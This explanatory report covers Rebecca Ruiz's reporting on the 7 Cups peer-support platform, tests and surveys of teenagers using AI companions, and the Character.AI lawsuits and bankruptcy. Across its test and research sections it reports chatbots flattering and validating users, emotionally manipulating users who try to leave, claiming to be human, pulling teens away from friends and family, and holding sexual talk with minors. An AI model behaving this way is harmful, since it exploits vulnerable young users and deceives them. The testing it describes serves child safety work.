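# Rebecca Ruiz's reporting on AI companions, chatbots and youth mental health

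## Who is Rebecca Ruiz, and how does she report on technology and mental health?

Rebecca Ruiz is a journalist who covers mental health, digital culture and technology for Mashable, an online news outlet. She is particularly interested in AI chatbots, young people's well-being, and what AI might contribute to mental health care. Her best documented work is an investigation of 7 Cups, a website and app where people in distress talk to volunteer strangers. She began it in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The following account of her work draws on interviews, biographies and the public record, not on the text of her Mashable articles.

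### Career

Ruiz studied at Sarah Lawrence College and then at the journalism school of the University of California, Berkeley. Before joining Mashable, she wrote for Forbes, directed special reports at The American Prospect, and worked as both a reporter and an editor for NBC News Digital. According to an older biography from Aspen Ideas, which runs a festival of public talks, she had already reported on mental health for more than a decade and had also written for The Atlantic, Slate, HuffPost and Aeon.

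AI was a later addition to Ruiz's beat. When OnePitch (2023), a firm that helps publicists reach reporters, interviewed her for its podcast, they discussed stories about suicidal feelings and long COVID, managing negative emotions online, and ketamine as a depression treatment on TikTok. According to the podcast's description, she was interested in how people's mental health unfolds within digital culture. She also talked about which email subject lines catch her attention, which is relevant because the 7 Cups investigation started with publicists' pitches.

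The last firm evidence that Ruiz works at Mashable is from January 2026, when CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas, listed her as a senior reporter there. No later source has turned up that confirms she is still there or reports that she left. In February 2026, more than 80% of the union at Mashable's parent company, Ziff Davis, backed a vote of no confidence in an executive after several rounds of layoffs in two years, according to The NewsGuild of New York's *Ziff Davis Creators Guild to Company Exec Kate Gutman* (2026). This doesn't show whether Ruiz was affected, but it is a reason not to assume that her January job title still holds in December.

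The CES listing was for a 7 January session on youth mental health sponsored by the American Psychological Association (APA). APA's *Youth Mental Health* page names three other speakers: Linda Charmaraman, who studies adolescents and social technology at Wellesley College; Janine Jones, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara; and Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. According to *2026 Linda Charmaraman CES* (2026), from the Wellesley Centers for Women, Charmaraman told the audience, largely technology professionals, that she wanted the major companies to agree to go slower so that they could stop racing competitors to release products and instead design for their most vulnerable users from the start. The account covers only Charmaraman's remarks, not Ruiz's, but Ruiz had already described a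 similar race among the companies behind emotional support platforms.

### Teenagers and chatbots

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use, or that a company designed, as a friend, partner or confidant. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Meta AI, do many tasks and are not mainly for companionship. The two categories overlap, since a teenager can confide in ChatGPT as easily as in a product sold for that purpose, and some surveys count both as companion use.

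AI companions became a mental health story because of the number of teenagers using them and several deaths. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), a study of what parents and child psychology experts think of these products, cites a survey in which 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions. Nearly a third had used them for social interaction or emotional connection, including romance. The paper also refers to two adolescents who died by suicide after prolonged conversations with AI companions. By the end of 2025, the families of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, had gone to court, and PolitiFact was describing news reports of children who had died after secret conversations with chatbots as some parents' worst nightmares.

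A death that follows a conversation with a chatbot does not prove that the conversation caused it, and most teenagers who use these products come to no such harm. Young users also benefit from them. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. Some posters described AI companions as a source of comfort and recognition, and as a place to explore their identity or rehearse a relationship. Others, or perhaps sometimes the same people, described trouble at school, fewer human contacts and emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a chatbot that harms a person's well-being or relationships. Because Reddit users choose whether to post, the study cannot show how common either experience is. Its most useful finding may be that users who knew the companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and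 grief towards it. If that holds widely, reminding a teenager that the chatbot is not a person will not do much by itself. PhillyVoice's *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (2026) suggests that adolescents may be especially prone to such feelings because they are still forming a sense of self and often crave social validation.

Lonely people looked online for an available, anonymous listener for years before language models could provide one. Ruiz investigated that earlier market.

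### The 7 Cups investigation

The psychologist Glen Moriarty founded 7 Cups in 2013. People who want support, called members, pick a volunteer "listener" from a list and start a free text chat at any hour. *Adjusting an Available Online Peer Support Platform* (Baumel and Schueller, 2016) describes how the platform works. Everyone uses an anonymous user name. Listeners first complete a computerised course on active listening, with videos, text and quizzes. Their profiles show their country, age, preferred topics and average ratings from members. The company also sells therapy and keeps separate areas for adults and teenagers.

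In *How a Mashable senior reporter exposed hidden dangers of online teen peer-support forums*, Ruiz told Karen Blum of the Association of Health Care Journalists how her investigation began (Blum, 2024). In October 2022, companies kept pitching her essentially the same service, a way to talk to somebody and feel less lonely. She already knew 7 Cups from covering digital mental health. She also knew of peer support specialists, who combine their own experience of illness with specific training to help others, and she thought platforms offering something close to this could be empowering. So she planned what her newsroom calls a utility, an article explaining what the services offer and how they work, rather than an exposé.

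She then talked to users and read what people had written about 7 Cups on Reddit and Medium, some of it negative. Searching further, she found a University of California, Irvine report noting that California had ended a multimillion-dollar contract with 7 Cups without explanation. "That got my attention," she told Blum.

The contract was part of a large public experiment, California's Innovation Technology Suite, which the state renamed Help@Hand in 2019. The project set out to bring mental health apps into the public system. *Help@Hand Statewide Evaluation* (UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, 2024) reports that it ran from 2017 to 2024 on a budget of about $101 million. 7 Cups was one of its first two apps. The California Mental Health Services Authority (CalMHSA, 2023), which ran the procurement, describes an open call for vendors, an independent panel that narrowed the field to five,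 demonstrations to county staff, and hands-on testing by staff and end users. Since 7 Cups had passed this selection process and then lost the contract with no public reason, the loss was an obvious thing to ask about. UC Irvine evaluated the project and published regularly on it, beginning with *Help@Hand Statewide Evaluation Annual Update-Year 1* (Sorkin, Mukamel and colleagues, 2020). Ruiz does not tell Blum which of the university's reports she read.

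The explainer became a series of five stories. Ruiz first realized she would need at least two, one of them about California. Her editor then suggested covering teenagers' safety separately from the trolling, bullying and abuse that any user might face. Another story looked at why online child exploitation is so hard to fight. Ruiz left out other material, such as what she had on the platforms' business models, because it did not suit Mashable's audience. C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims of online abuse, notes in its summary of the series that it also covered competitors of 7 Cups such as Wisdo Health, Circles and HearMe.

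To find sources, she searched social media for people who had already complained publicly. She also found people involved in the platform who believed in its mission and were sad or frustrated about what they had seen, and some of them led her to others. This is a sensible way into a closed community, but because it attracts more disappointed people than satisfied ones, it can establish that something happened and how, but not how often.

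#### Verification

To test who could get onto 7 Cups, Ruiz opened fake accounts, some as a minor and some as an adult. She made so many that she lost count. She could not do the same on the other platforms, mostly because they charged money. "If you're free, anybody can walk in the door," she told Blum.

If a reporter can enter as a child, so can any adult. The separate area for teenagers protects them only as far as people tell the truth about their age, and the age on a listener's profile is only as reliable as the check used to verify it. Common Sense Media has since used a similar method in its risk assessments of AI companions, in which testers pose as teenagers. Those assessments record how a product responds, while Ruiz's accounts showed who could get in.

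Researchers who worked with 7 Cups had taken a more favourable view of its safety. Baumel, Tinkelman and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Peer-Support Platform (7Cups) as an Adjunct Treatment for Women With Postpartum Depression*, acknowledge that the platform trains lay people without any in-person guidance or screening. They argue that reputation partly makes up for this, because members continually rate listeners, everyone can see the ratings, and listeners can earn a "verified" badge. But an experienced listener awards that badge after checking the candidate's listening skills. It doesn't confirm who the listener is, and a person set on manipulating a teenager may listen very well. The women in the study's programme also saw only highly rated listeners on its dedicated page, so good results there don't rule out serious problems on the open site.

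Other protections relied on users' honesty or their willingness to report one another. 7 Cups is not for people in crisis, and members confirm at signup that they are not in one, according to *Systemic therapy informed self-help and paraprofessional training in a naturalistic setting*, the protocol for a trial on the platform. Staff generally do not monitor chat transcripts but may look at some when they detect suspicious activity, according to the company's privacy policy, as quoted in a Mozilla Foundation review. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Guide to 7 Cups* calls the overall tone supportive and positive but warns that users can do little about a troubling post except flag it, and that the lack of oversight could make the experience damaging for some teenagers.

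#### Growth

Ruiz attributes the platforms' weak identity checks to commercial pressure. Free users don't cover the platforms' costs, so the platforms compete for contracts with employers, insurers and employee assistance programmes (the counselling benefits that employers buy for staff). Those buyers want to see a very large number of users. Every identity check makes some people give up at signup, so a company that needs to grow quickly has a reason to check less.

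This is her interpretation of the market, and the interview includes no internal document showing that 7 Cups reasoned this way. It fits the contrast she found between free and paid services. Charging a fee would keep out impostors, but it would also keep out people who came because they could not afford anything else.

#### Abuse

Some vulnerable people who went to 7 Cups for support met users who told them to kill themselves. Ruiz, who counts suicide prevention among her areas of expertise, concluded at this point that bad actors could misuse such platforms and that the platforms "probably cause more damage than benefit."

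The law firm's summary describes the worst case. A 42-year-old man posed as a 15-year-old boy, and a 14-year-old girl sent him explicit photos of herself. He also encouraged her to leave her family and join him in another state. The firm, C.A. Goldberg, is not neutral about the series, since Ruiz quoted its founder, Carrie Goldberg, and the firm's page ends by inviting victims to get in touch. Still, the case shows that someone had used the gap in age checks to reach a child, which the fake accounts could only suggest.

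Neither the interview nor the firm's summary includes a count of such cases, so "more damage than benefit" is Ruiz's judgement. Earlier research found high satisfaction among 7 Cups users, which can be consistent with her view if most conversations on the platform go well and a few go terribly.

### Her views on digital mental health

Ruiz has some sympathy for these companies. She told Blum that she appreciated their attempt to fill a gap, that good, affordable care is hard to find, and that not everybody needs or wants therapy. But she objects to the assumption that a new mental health product must help because its makers mean well. "No matter how noble the intentions are, it's still the internet," she said. She thought it unfair that young people desperate for someone to understand them were searching for help in a place that nobody had built for their safety.

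She also holds that where regulation is weak, there are few ways besides journalism to hold such platforms to account. Digital mental health was largely unregulated when she spoke, although she thought the US Food and Drug Administration might do more. There are arguably other checks. Goldberg's firm says it forced the closure of Omegle, a site that paired strangers for chats, by arguing that the product itself was defective. California, as a customer, ended its contract. But California gave no public reason, and it took a reporter to find out why, which tends to support Ruiz's point.

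The response she valued most came from a source who had never expected their voice to matter. People working in digital mental health also thanked her. She kept reporting on 7 Cups, and in April 2025 she wrote about therapists who objected that the company had listed them in its directory without their consent.

Ruiz said all this about peer-support platforms, where people talk to each other, so not all of her conclusions apply to AI. A chatbot user isn't talking to a 42-year-old man pretending to be a boy, or to a bored troll, so the dangers of chatbots must have other sources. The problem of age applies more directly, because a company that takes users' word for their age cannot tell children from adults, whether a volunteer or a program answers their messages.

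## What do tests and surveys show about teenagers and AI companions?

In April 2025 Common Sense Media published tests of AI companions, and Mashable covered them. *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee by Common Sense Media's director of AI programmes, lists a Mashable article headlined "AI companions unsafe for teens under 18, researchers say" among the press coverage. The list doesn't name the article's author, so it doesn't show whether Ruiz wrote it.

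### The April 2025 tests

Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) announced risk assessments of several products, including Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. Doctors from Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford's medical school, took part. Character.AI hosts millions of characters that users have written for one another, while a Replika user customises a single companion. Of the three, only Character.AI allowed teenage users.

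The testers started from a list of harms that drew on *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), a classification of harmful chatbot behaviour towards users. It included verbal abuse, manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. The testers then opened accounts as teenagers and as adults and tried to elicit each harm.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that Character.AI refused many prompts from teen accounts but did much worse in voice mode. Some testers who switched from typing to talking had conversations that seemed to have no teen safeguards, and one companion was willing to engage sexually with a user who had given their age as 14.

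Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* describes similar problems across the products. Companions supported testers who proposed to drop out of school or move out without a plan. When testers mentioned that friends were worried about their use of a companion, it discouraged them from listening to those friends. Companions also claimed to be real, and to eat and sleep.

Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Its reviewers saw some good in Character.AI, where a teenager might raise things they couldn't yet discuss with people they knew, get decent advice about being a friend, or write stories. But most companions will discuss almost anything, and the reviewers argued that you can't separate the good from the bad.

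One successful attempt shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how many teenagers run into the same failure, since the testers were looking for failures and most users presumably aren't. The advice therefore rests on a judgement that the worst outcomes are bad enough to act on without knowing how common they are. That seems reasonable when teenagers use companions for entertainment, but harder to defend for a teenager with nobody else to talk to. Common Sense Media was also supporting bills on AI companions in California and New York when it published the tests.

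In The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots* (2025), Character.AI's head of communications said that the company took safety seriously and had added a feature that detects conversations about self-harm and in some cases shows users a crisis line. The founder of Nomi's parent company said that Nomi was not for under-18s. Neither company responded to the findings themselves. Nomi's answer also depends on a working age check, and the testers easily got past the age gates.

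### Fifty hours on Character.AI

Two US advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tried to count harmful replies from Character.AI chatbots. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* explains that adult researchers created accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. One of them, 13-year-old Emma, loves Star Wars, has autism and depression, and often feels lonely. Character.AI's minimum age was 13, so the researchers registered 12-year-old Olivia as 13 and had her tell each bot she was 12.

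For each child, the researchers chose ten characters with at least 5,000 earlier interactions each. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five minutes. They then dropped the characters that mostly echoed the user and held longer conversations with the 26 that offered ideas and asked questions. Over about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful interactions, roughly one every five minutes. They counted each reply with harmful content as one interaction, whatever its length.

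Grooming and sexual exploitation made up 296 of these, all from characters with adult personas. Another 173 involved emotional manipulation, such as a bot claiming to be human or to feel abandoned while the child was away. The researchers put 98 under violence and self-harm, 58 under mental health risks, and 44 under racism and hate speech.

The total gives serious and minor incidents equal weight. A Star Wars character telling a 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she wasn't taking her antidepressants counts once, and so does a character complaining about being left alone. The rate of one every five minutes is also not what an ordinary user would encounter, because the researchers kept the livelier characters and sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves. Still, the characters were well used and every account had a child's birth date, so the company could not blame the results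 on obscure bots or on children posing as adults.

Character.AI had already announced protections for teenagers. In December 2024 it limited what they could type and what bots could reply, and in March 2025 it introduced a weekly activity report for parents. The researchers found that the parental option did not appear when they set up a teen account, so a teenager had to look for it. Robb of Common Sense Media notes in a presentation that the company banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. Both tests therefore describe a service that teenagers can no longer officially use.

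### Meta AI

Teenagers had to seek out Character.AI, but Meta AI was already in Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, alongside messages from their friends. Torney told the Senate that users could not turn it off. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with minors in the newspaper's tests. Reuters later obtained Meta's internal policies. *Your Teen's AI Buddy Can Be a Danger* (Sultan, 2026) recounts that they had allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." The policies are more telling than a bad transcript because they show what Meta had been willing to permit, not just what a persistent tester can get past the filters. Meta said it had since fixed the problem.

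In August 2025 Common Sense Media (2025) advised that nobody under 18 use Meta AI, after its testers had posed as 14-year-olds. Torney says Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations that clearly involved suicide or self-harm. When a tester described a month of extreme dieting and asked for weight-loss influencers to follow, Meta AI provided a list. Torney says The Washington Post reviewed the testing and independently corroborated many of the results. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* also credits the chatbot with supportive language about sexual orientation and gender identity, and with useful crisis resources when its safety systems worked.

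Meta repeatedly said it had fixed what the testers found, and in late August it changed how its chatbots responded to teenagers. On 12 September, Torney's team still got harmful replies about eating disorders. Common Sense Media had given Meta only two business days' notice before publishing, which is too short to fix much, but that doesn't explain the September results.

In November, Common Sense Media (2025) reported on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI together. The chatbots handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm better than before, but they consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. Companies may have started by fixing the problems that testers and reporters had already made public.

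### How many teenagers use companions?

The 72% figure for US teenagers comes from a survey that Common Sense Media ran in April and May 2025. It had 1,060 respondents aged 13 to 17, according to MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*. According to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), 72% had used a companion at least once. Just over half used one at least a few times a month.

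The 72% figure depends on what counts as a companion. The survey defined the term as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) notes that this included ChatGPT and Claude as well as Character.AI and Replika. Robb's slides show that the survey excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that just answer questions, but it included chatting about your day or anything else on your mind. A boy who once asked ChatGPT what it thought of his football team could therefore count towards the 72%, the same as a girl who talks to a Character.AI boyfriend every night.

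A broad definition is defensible, and *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts by parents and teenagers, also uses one. But the survey asked about something much looser than companionship, so repeating its number without the definition is misleading. Axios reported that 72% of teenagers "use AI for companionship", and by November Common Sense Media itself was writing that three in four did so, including for emotional and mental health support.

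The narrower questions in Common Sense Media's survey are more useful, though even the third of teenagers who had used companions socially may include some who only role-played or practised conversation. A third of users had chosen to discuss something important with a companion instead of a person, and about as many had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. But 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with companions. The survey therefore gives rather weak support to the description by Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, of "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines".

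In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, 42% of students said they or a friend used AI for mental health support, as a friend, or to escape from real life. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, cites this as evidence of the products' popularity. But several students can answer yes because of the same friend, so 42% is not the share of students who use AI in these ways themselves.

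Gallup's November 2026 survey, conducted with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, asked 15,925 young people about their own use of AI, according to the Russian newspaper Век's *Исследование* (2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, compared with 68% who had asked it for advice and 82% who had looked up information. In most countries, users gave their AI companionship a middling rating, but among those with AI friends, almost half of Australians and only 12% of Poles called the relationship high quality. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

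Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found a similar share in 11 countries. More than a third of its respondents had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Both surveys include young adults (Gallup's respondents were 15 to 22), so neither replaces the American figure for 13- to 17-year-olds. But they suggest that about a third is a better guess than three-quarters for the share who use AI as a companion in the ordinary sense.

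Many people may use Character.AI for role-play rather than friendship. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,468 character descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts for *Caught in a Mafia Romance*. They found users who wanted to act out romances, often with a dominant male character, or to build fantasy stories. The study covers users in general rather than teenagers specifically, and a description shows what its writer wanted, not what the chatbot did. But if teenagers behave similarly, some of what surveys count as companionship is closer to interactive fiction. It may still be harmful, since a substantial number of the romantic scenarios involved violence or unequal power.

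### How a chatbot could produce emotional dependence

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct or challenge them. It comes partly from training in which developers ask people to judge a model's replies, then adjust the model towards the replies those people prefer. People like agreement, so the model learns to agree. Claypool credits this explanation to researchers at Anthropic but notes that models can show the tendency before this stage, so the text they first learned from may also contribute. OpenAI reduced sycophancy in later versions of ChatGPT, so developers have some control over it.

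Suppose a lonely 14-year-old tells an AI companion that her friends are ignoring her. It takes her side and asks her to say more. Torney describes combining validation with follow-up questions as a way to keep users in the conversation. The girl feels better, and she can get the same relief at two in the morning, when no friend would answer. A friend might also be busy or think she was partly to blame.

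After a few weeks, the teenager has told the companion more about her troubles than she has told anyone else, and talking to people begins to seem like more effort for less comfort. She sees her friends less and gets less practice at making up after a quarrel. Claypool argues that loneliness normally pushes people to seek company, so a chatbot that soothes the feeling can leave the isolation in place or make it worse. She is then lonelier and has more reason to open the app.

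Some products also make it hard to leave. Claypool describes a Harvard Business School study of 1,200 interactions in which users tried to say goodbye to one of six companion apps. In 37.4% of them, the app responded with emotional manipulation, such as implying that the user was neglecting it, and this often kept people talking. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) cites earlier work on companions that act disappointed when users go. The adults who tested Character.AI for ParentsTogether Action knew they were talking to chatbots, but all of them still felt somewhat compelled to continue longer than they had intended. The Star's *What teens are doing with those role-playing chatbots* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that people spend at least as long on role-playing apps as on TikTok.

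OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It said ChatGPT might point to a crisis line at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later. The safeguards may therefore protect the most dependent users least, because those users have the longest conversations.

Torney gives an example of how sycophancy can affect someone who is seriously ill. A tester with symptoms of psychosis told ChatGPT that a council of gods advised her day and night and that her mother wanted to take them away. The chatbot called the connection sacred and hers alone. Torney says it encouraged her to distrust her family. In the transcript, though, the chatbot also asked whether she had talked to her mother and suggested that her mother might not understand. It never raised the possibility that she was unwell in the published exchange.

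### Does use help or harm?

OpenAI and MIT followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks. Those who spent more time each day with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence. Claypool takes this to suggest that the products can worsen loneliness, but loneliness may also have led participants to chat longer. Gallup found the same association among young people, and Gault quotes its researchers as saying they could not tell which came first.

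There is some evidence that loneliness often does come first. In a survey by the British nonprofit Internet Matters, which Claypool also cites, 12% of young companion users said they used one because they had nobody else to speak to. Among vulnerable children, such as those with disabilities or special educational needs, the figure was 23%. The same child can turn to a companion out of loneliness and become lonelier by using it, and the 14-year-old above was lonely before she opened the app.

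The evidence that companions help is also limited. Another Harvard Business School study found that talking to a companion reduced adults' loneliness more than watching YouTube did, but the sessions lasted 15 minutes and the study ran for a week. In a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3%, or about 30 people, credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of them are right, keeping everyone away from companions would do serious harm. But their own reports can't show what would have happened without Replika, and according to The Markup, Common Sense Media's reviewers objected that the students had used it for only a month.

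There is less evidence on teenagers themselves. In the Reddit study by Namvarpour and colleagues, some posters described comfort and others described dependence. The study drew on 2,254 posts from the main Character.AI forum but only 545 from the ChatGPT forum, so its findings may not apply well to teenagers who confide in a general-purpose chatbot.

Researchers have also simulated troubled teenagers, which avoids exposing real ones to risk. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a small pilot study, they put six harmful proposals to each of ten chatbots. The chatbots endorsed almost a third of the proposals, and none opposed all six. The two companion chatbots endorsed 58%, while the eight in the role of therapist endorsed 25%. All ten responded to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three did not recognize a veiled reference to suicide and supported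 it.

Such results can go out of date quickly. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of this research, reports that newer models respond significantly better to explicit statements from simulated teenagers, and that most chatbots now offer crisis resources even when the wording is more typical of adolescents. It also cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave a fictional 13-year-old harmful content 44% of the time. Because such tests measure replies to a script, they can't show what share of teenagers come to harm or whether months of use make them ill.

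In December 2025 the American Institute for Boys and Men (2025), a research organisation, proposed ten studies to fill these gaps, which it thought could produce a usable evidence base within two years. It wanted researchers to map where harms occur and to test whether companions can be designed to send users back to real relationships. By assigning those designs at random, researchers could separate the effect of a companion from the effect of the loneliness that led a teenager to it.

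## What did the lawsuits allege, and how did the companies respond?

Carrie Goldberg, the lawyer Ruiz quoted in her 7 Cups series, based her case against Omegle on the site's design because US law largely protects websites from liability for what their users write. Families who sued chatbot companies from 2024 onwards took the same approach, arguing that the companies had designed products that were dangerous to children and sold them without adequate checks or warnings.

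### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them that August.

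Garcia's complaint alleged that Sewell became emotionally dependent on the chatbot, that it had sexual conversations with him, and that he withdrew from the people around him. According to the complaint, in their last exchange he suggested that he could come home to the chatbot, and it urged him to. A simple keyword filter for talk of suicide would not have flagged that exchange. Some chatbots in the later pilot study with simulated teenagers similarly missed a veiled reference.

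In a product liability case, the plaintiff tries to show that a defect in a product caused an injury. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's defects included characters that presented themselves as real people, sexual content that reached minors, and the lack of a working age check. She also alleged that the company had failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about. Character.AI said it was heartbroken by Sewell's death, and on the day Garcia sued, it announced new safety measures, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line. Google said it had played no part in developing Character.AI.

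Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, arguing that the public has a right to receive speech even when a machine composes it. It also pointed out that courts had rejected earlier suits blaming suicides on rock songs and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Unlike a song, though, a chatbot writes each reply to one person and can draw on what that person has just confided.

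In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She would not rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat Character.AI as a product where her claims concerned defects in the app, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

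When a court considers a request to dismiss, it assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not find that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, and she left the defendants free to raise the First Amendment again later. Her distinction between the app and the ideas expressed in it would have been hard to apply at trial, because a sexual message is content, but a company's decision to let a 14-year-old receive it is arguably part of the design.

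Other families sued around the same time. In December 2024, two Texas families alleged that Character.AI had harmed their children. One family said a chatbot had brought up self-harm unprompted with their 17-year-old son and had compared their limits on his screen time to abuse that might drive someone to murder. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, also sued. She had died by suicide in November 2023 after confiding in a chatbot based on Hero, a character in the video game *Omori*.

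In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and related suits on undisclosed financial terms. As a result, no jury weighed the chat logs against other events in Sewell's life, and no appeals court considered whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Conway's order may persuade other judges, but it doesn't bind them. The settlement is weak evidence about who was right, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because a public trial would cost more than settling, even if it won.

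### Character.AI's changes for teenagers

In December 2024, the month the Texas families sued, Character.AI introduced a separate model for users under 18, with filters meant to block harmful material, including sexual and violent content. The company also began notifying users after an hour of continuous use and gave more prominence to its disclaimers that characters are not real people. Some users complained that the characters had become too restricted and had lost their personality, which was a commercial problem because the product depends on it.

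The separate model could protect only the teenagers whom Character.AI recognised as teenagers, and in the 2025 tests, accounts with a child's birth date still got harmful replies. In October 2025 the company stopped using filtering as its main safeguard and announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November. Until then, it limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day. It also said it would estimate users' ages instead of relying only on the birth dates they entered. Teenagers could still read their old conversations and make videos and images.

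Character.AI described these as "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects more conservative than its competitors', according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. That was fair, since Meta and OpenAI were still letting teenagers talk to their general-purpose chatbots. But Character.AI did not concede that its product had harmed anyone. Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, said in an interview that November that he let his six-year-old daughter use the app on his account, under supervision.

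A ban doesn't require anyone to predict every way a conversation can go wrong, which is where the filters had failed. It also takes companions away from the teenagers most attached to them. Namvarpour and colleagues found Reddit users who felt grief and guilt towards chatbots they knew were artificial, so some teenagers probably experienced the ban as a loss. Others could move to a general-purpose chatbot or lie about their age. That doesn't make the ban a mistake, but a fall in the number of teenagers on Character.AI would not by itself show that fewer were relying on chatbots.

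In 2026 the company added more safeguards for the adults who remained. Giella says these included helping users who expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm find mental health resources, and monitoring conversations more closely.

### The bankruptcy and the users' chats

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that the platform would shut down if nobody made an acceptable bid.

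Character.ai blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In its court filing, it also cited the high cost of developing AI entertainment. The lawsuits were therefore one cause among several, but they also made the company harder to sell. In *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company's banker said litigation and regulatory risk had put buyers off. Investors had valued the company at about $1 billion in March 2023.

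Character.AI's most sensitive asset was what users had told its characters. The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, said the platform had 12 million monthly active users, who typically spent two hours a day on it. The office's filing, described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and said it suggested the company could sell at least some chat histories. But when users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it described itself as "a safe, confidential space".

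A language model can produce a reassuring sentence like that whatever the company's policy is, and a lonely 15-year-old could hardly be expected to know this. The features that make a companion easy to confide in had given the company a large store of users' private information, and in a bankruptcy a company's records are assets that creditors want it to sell.

At the urging of a group of states, the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser on how a sale would affect users. The US Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026). On 4 November the court approved the auction rules, which the company set out in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

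Ten days later the company picked an opening bidder for the app and its users' data, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the bidder offered $10 million and would take on certain liabilities. The proposed agreement did not require it to keep the existing privacy protections, and did not limit how it could use or pass on the data. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, arguing that naming it could expose its investment strategy. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

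The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They said the data covered more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and included IP addresses, location-related information and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. They argued that state law barred the sale of this data, and that nobody could take over the platform without the safeguards required by state laws on companion chatbots. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the company had promised users it would not sell their data. The US Trustee read the policy less categorically, so the strength of Bonta's argument may depend on the wording each user agreed to.

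On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate package for $20 million, which included a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's technology and other intellectual property. Disney had also agreed to pay $60 million to hire 66 Character.ai employees, nearly twice what Smirks and Pangs offered for the platform and its users.

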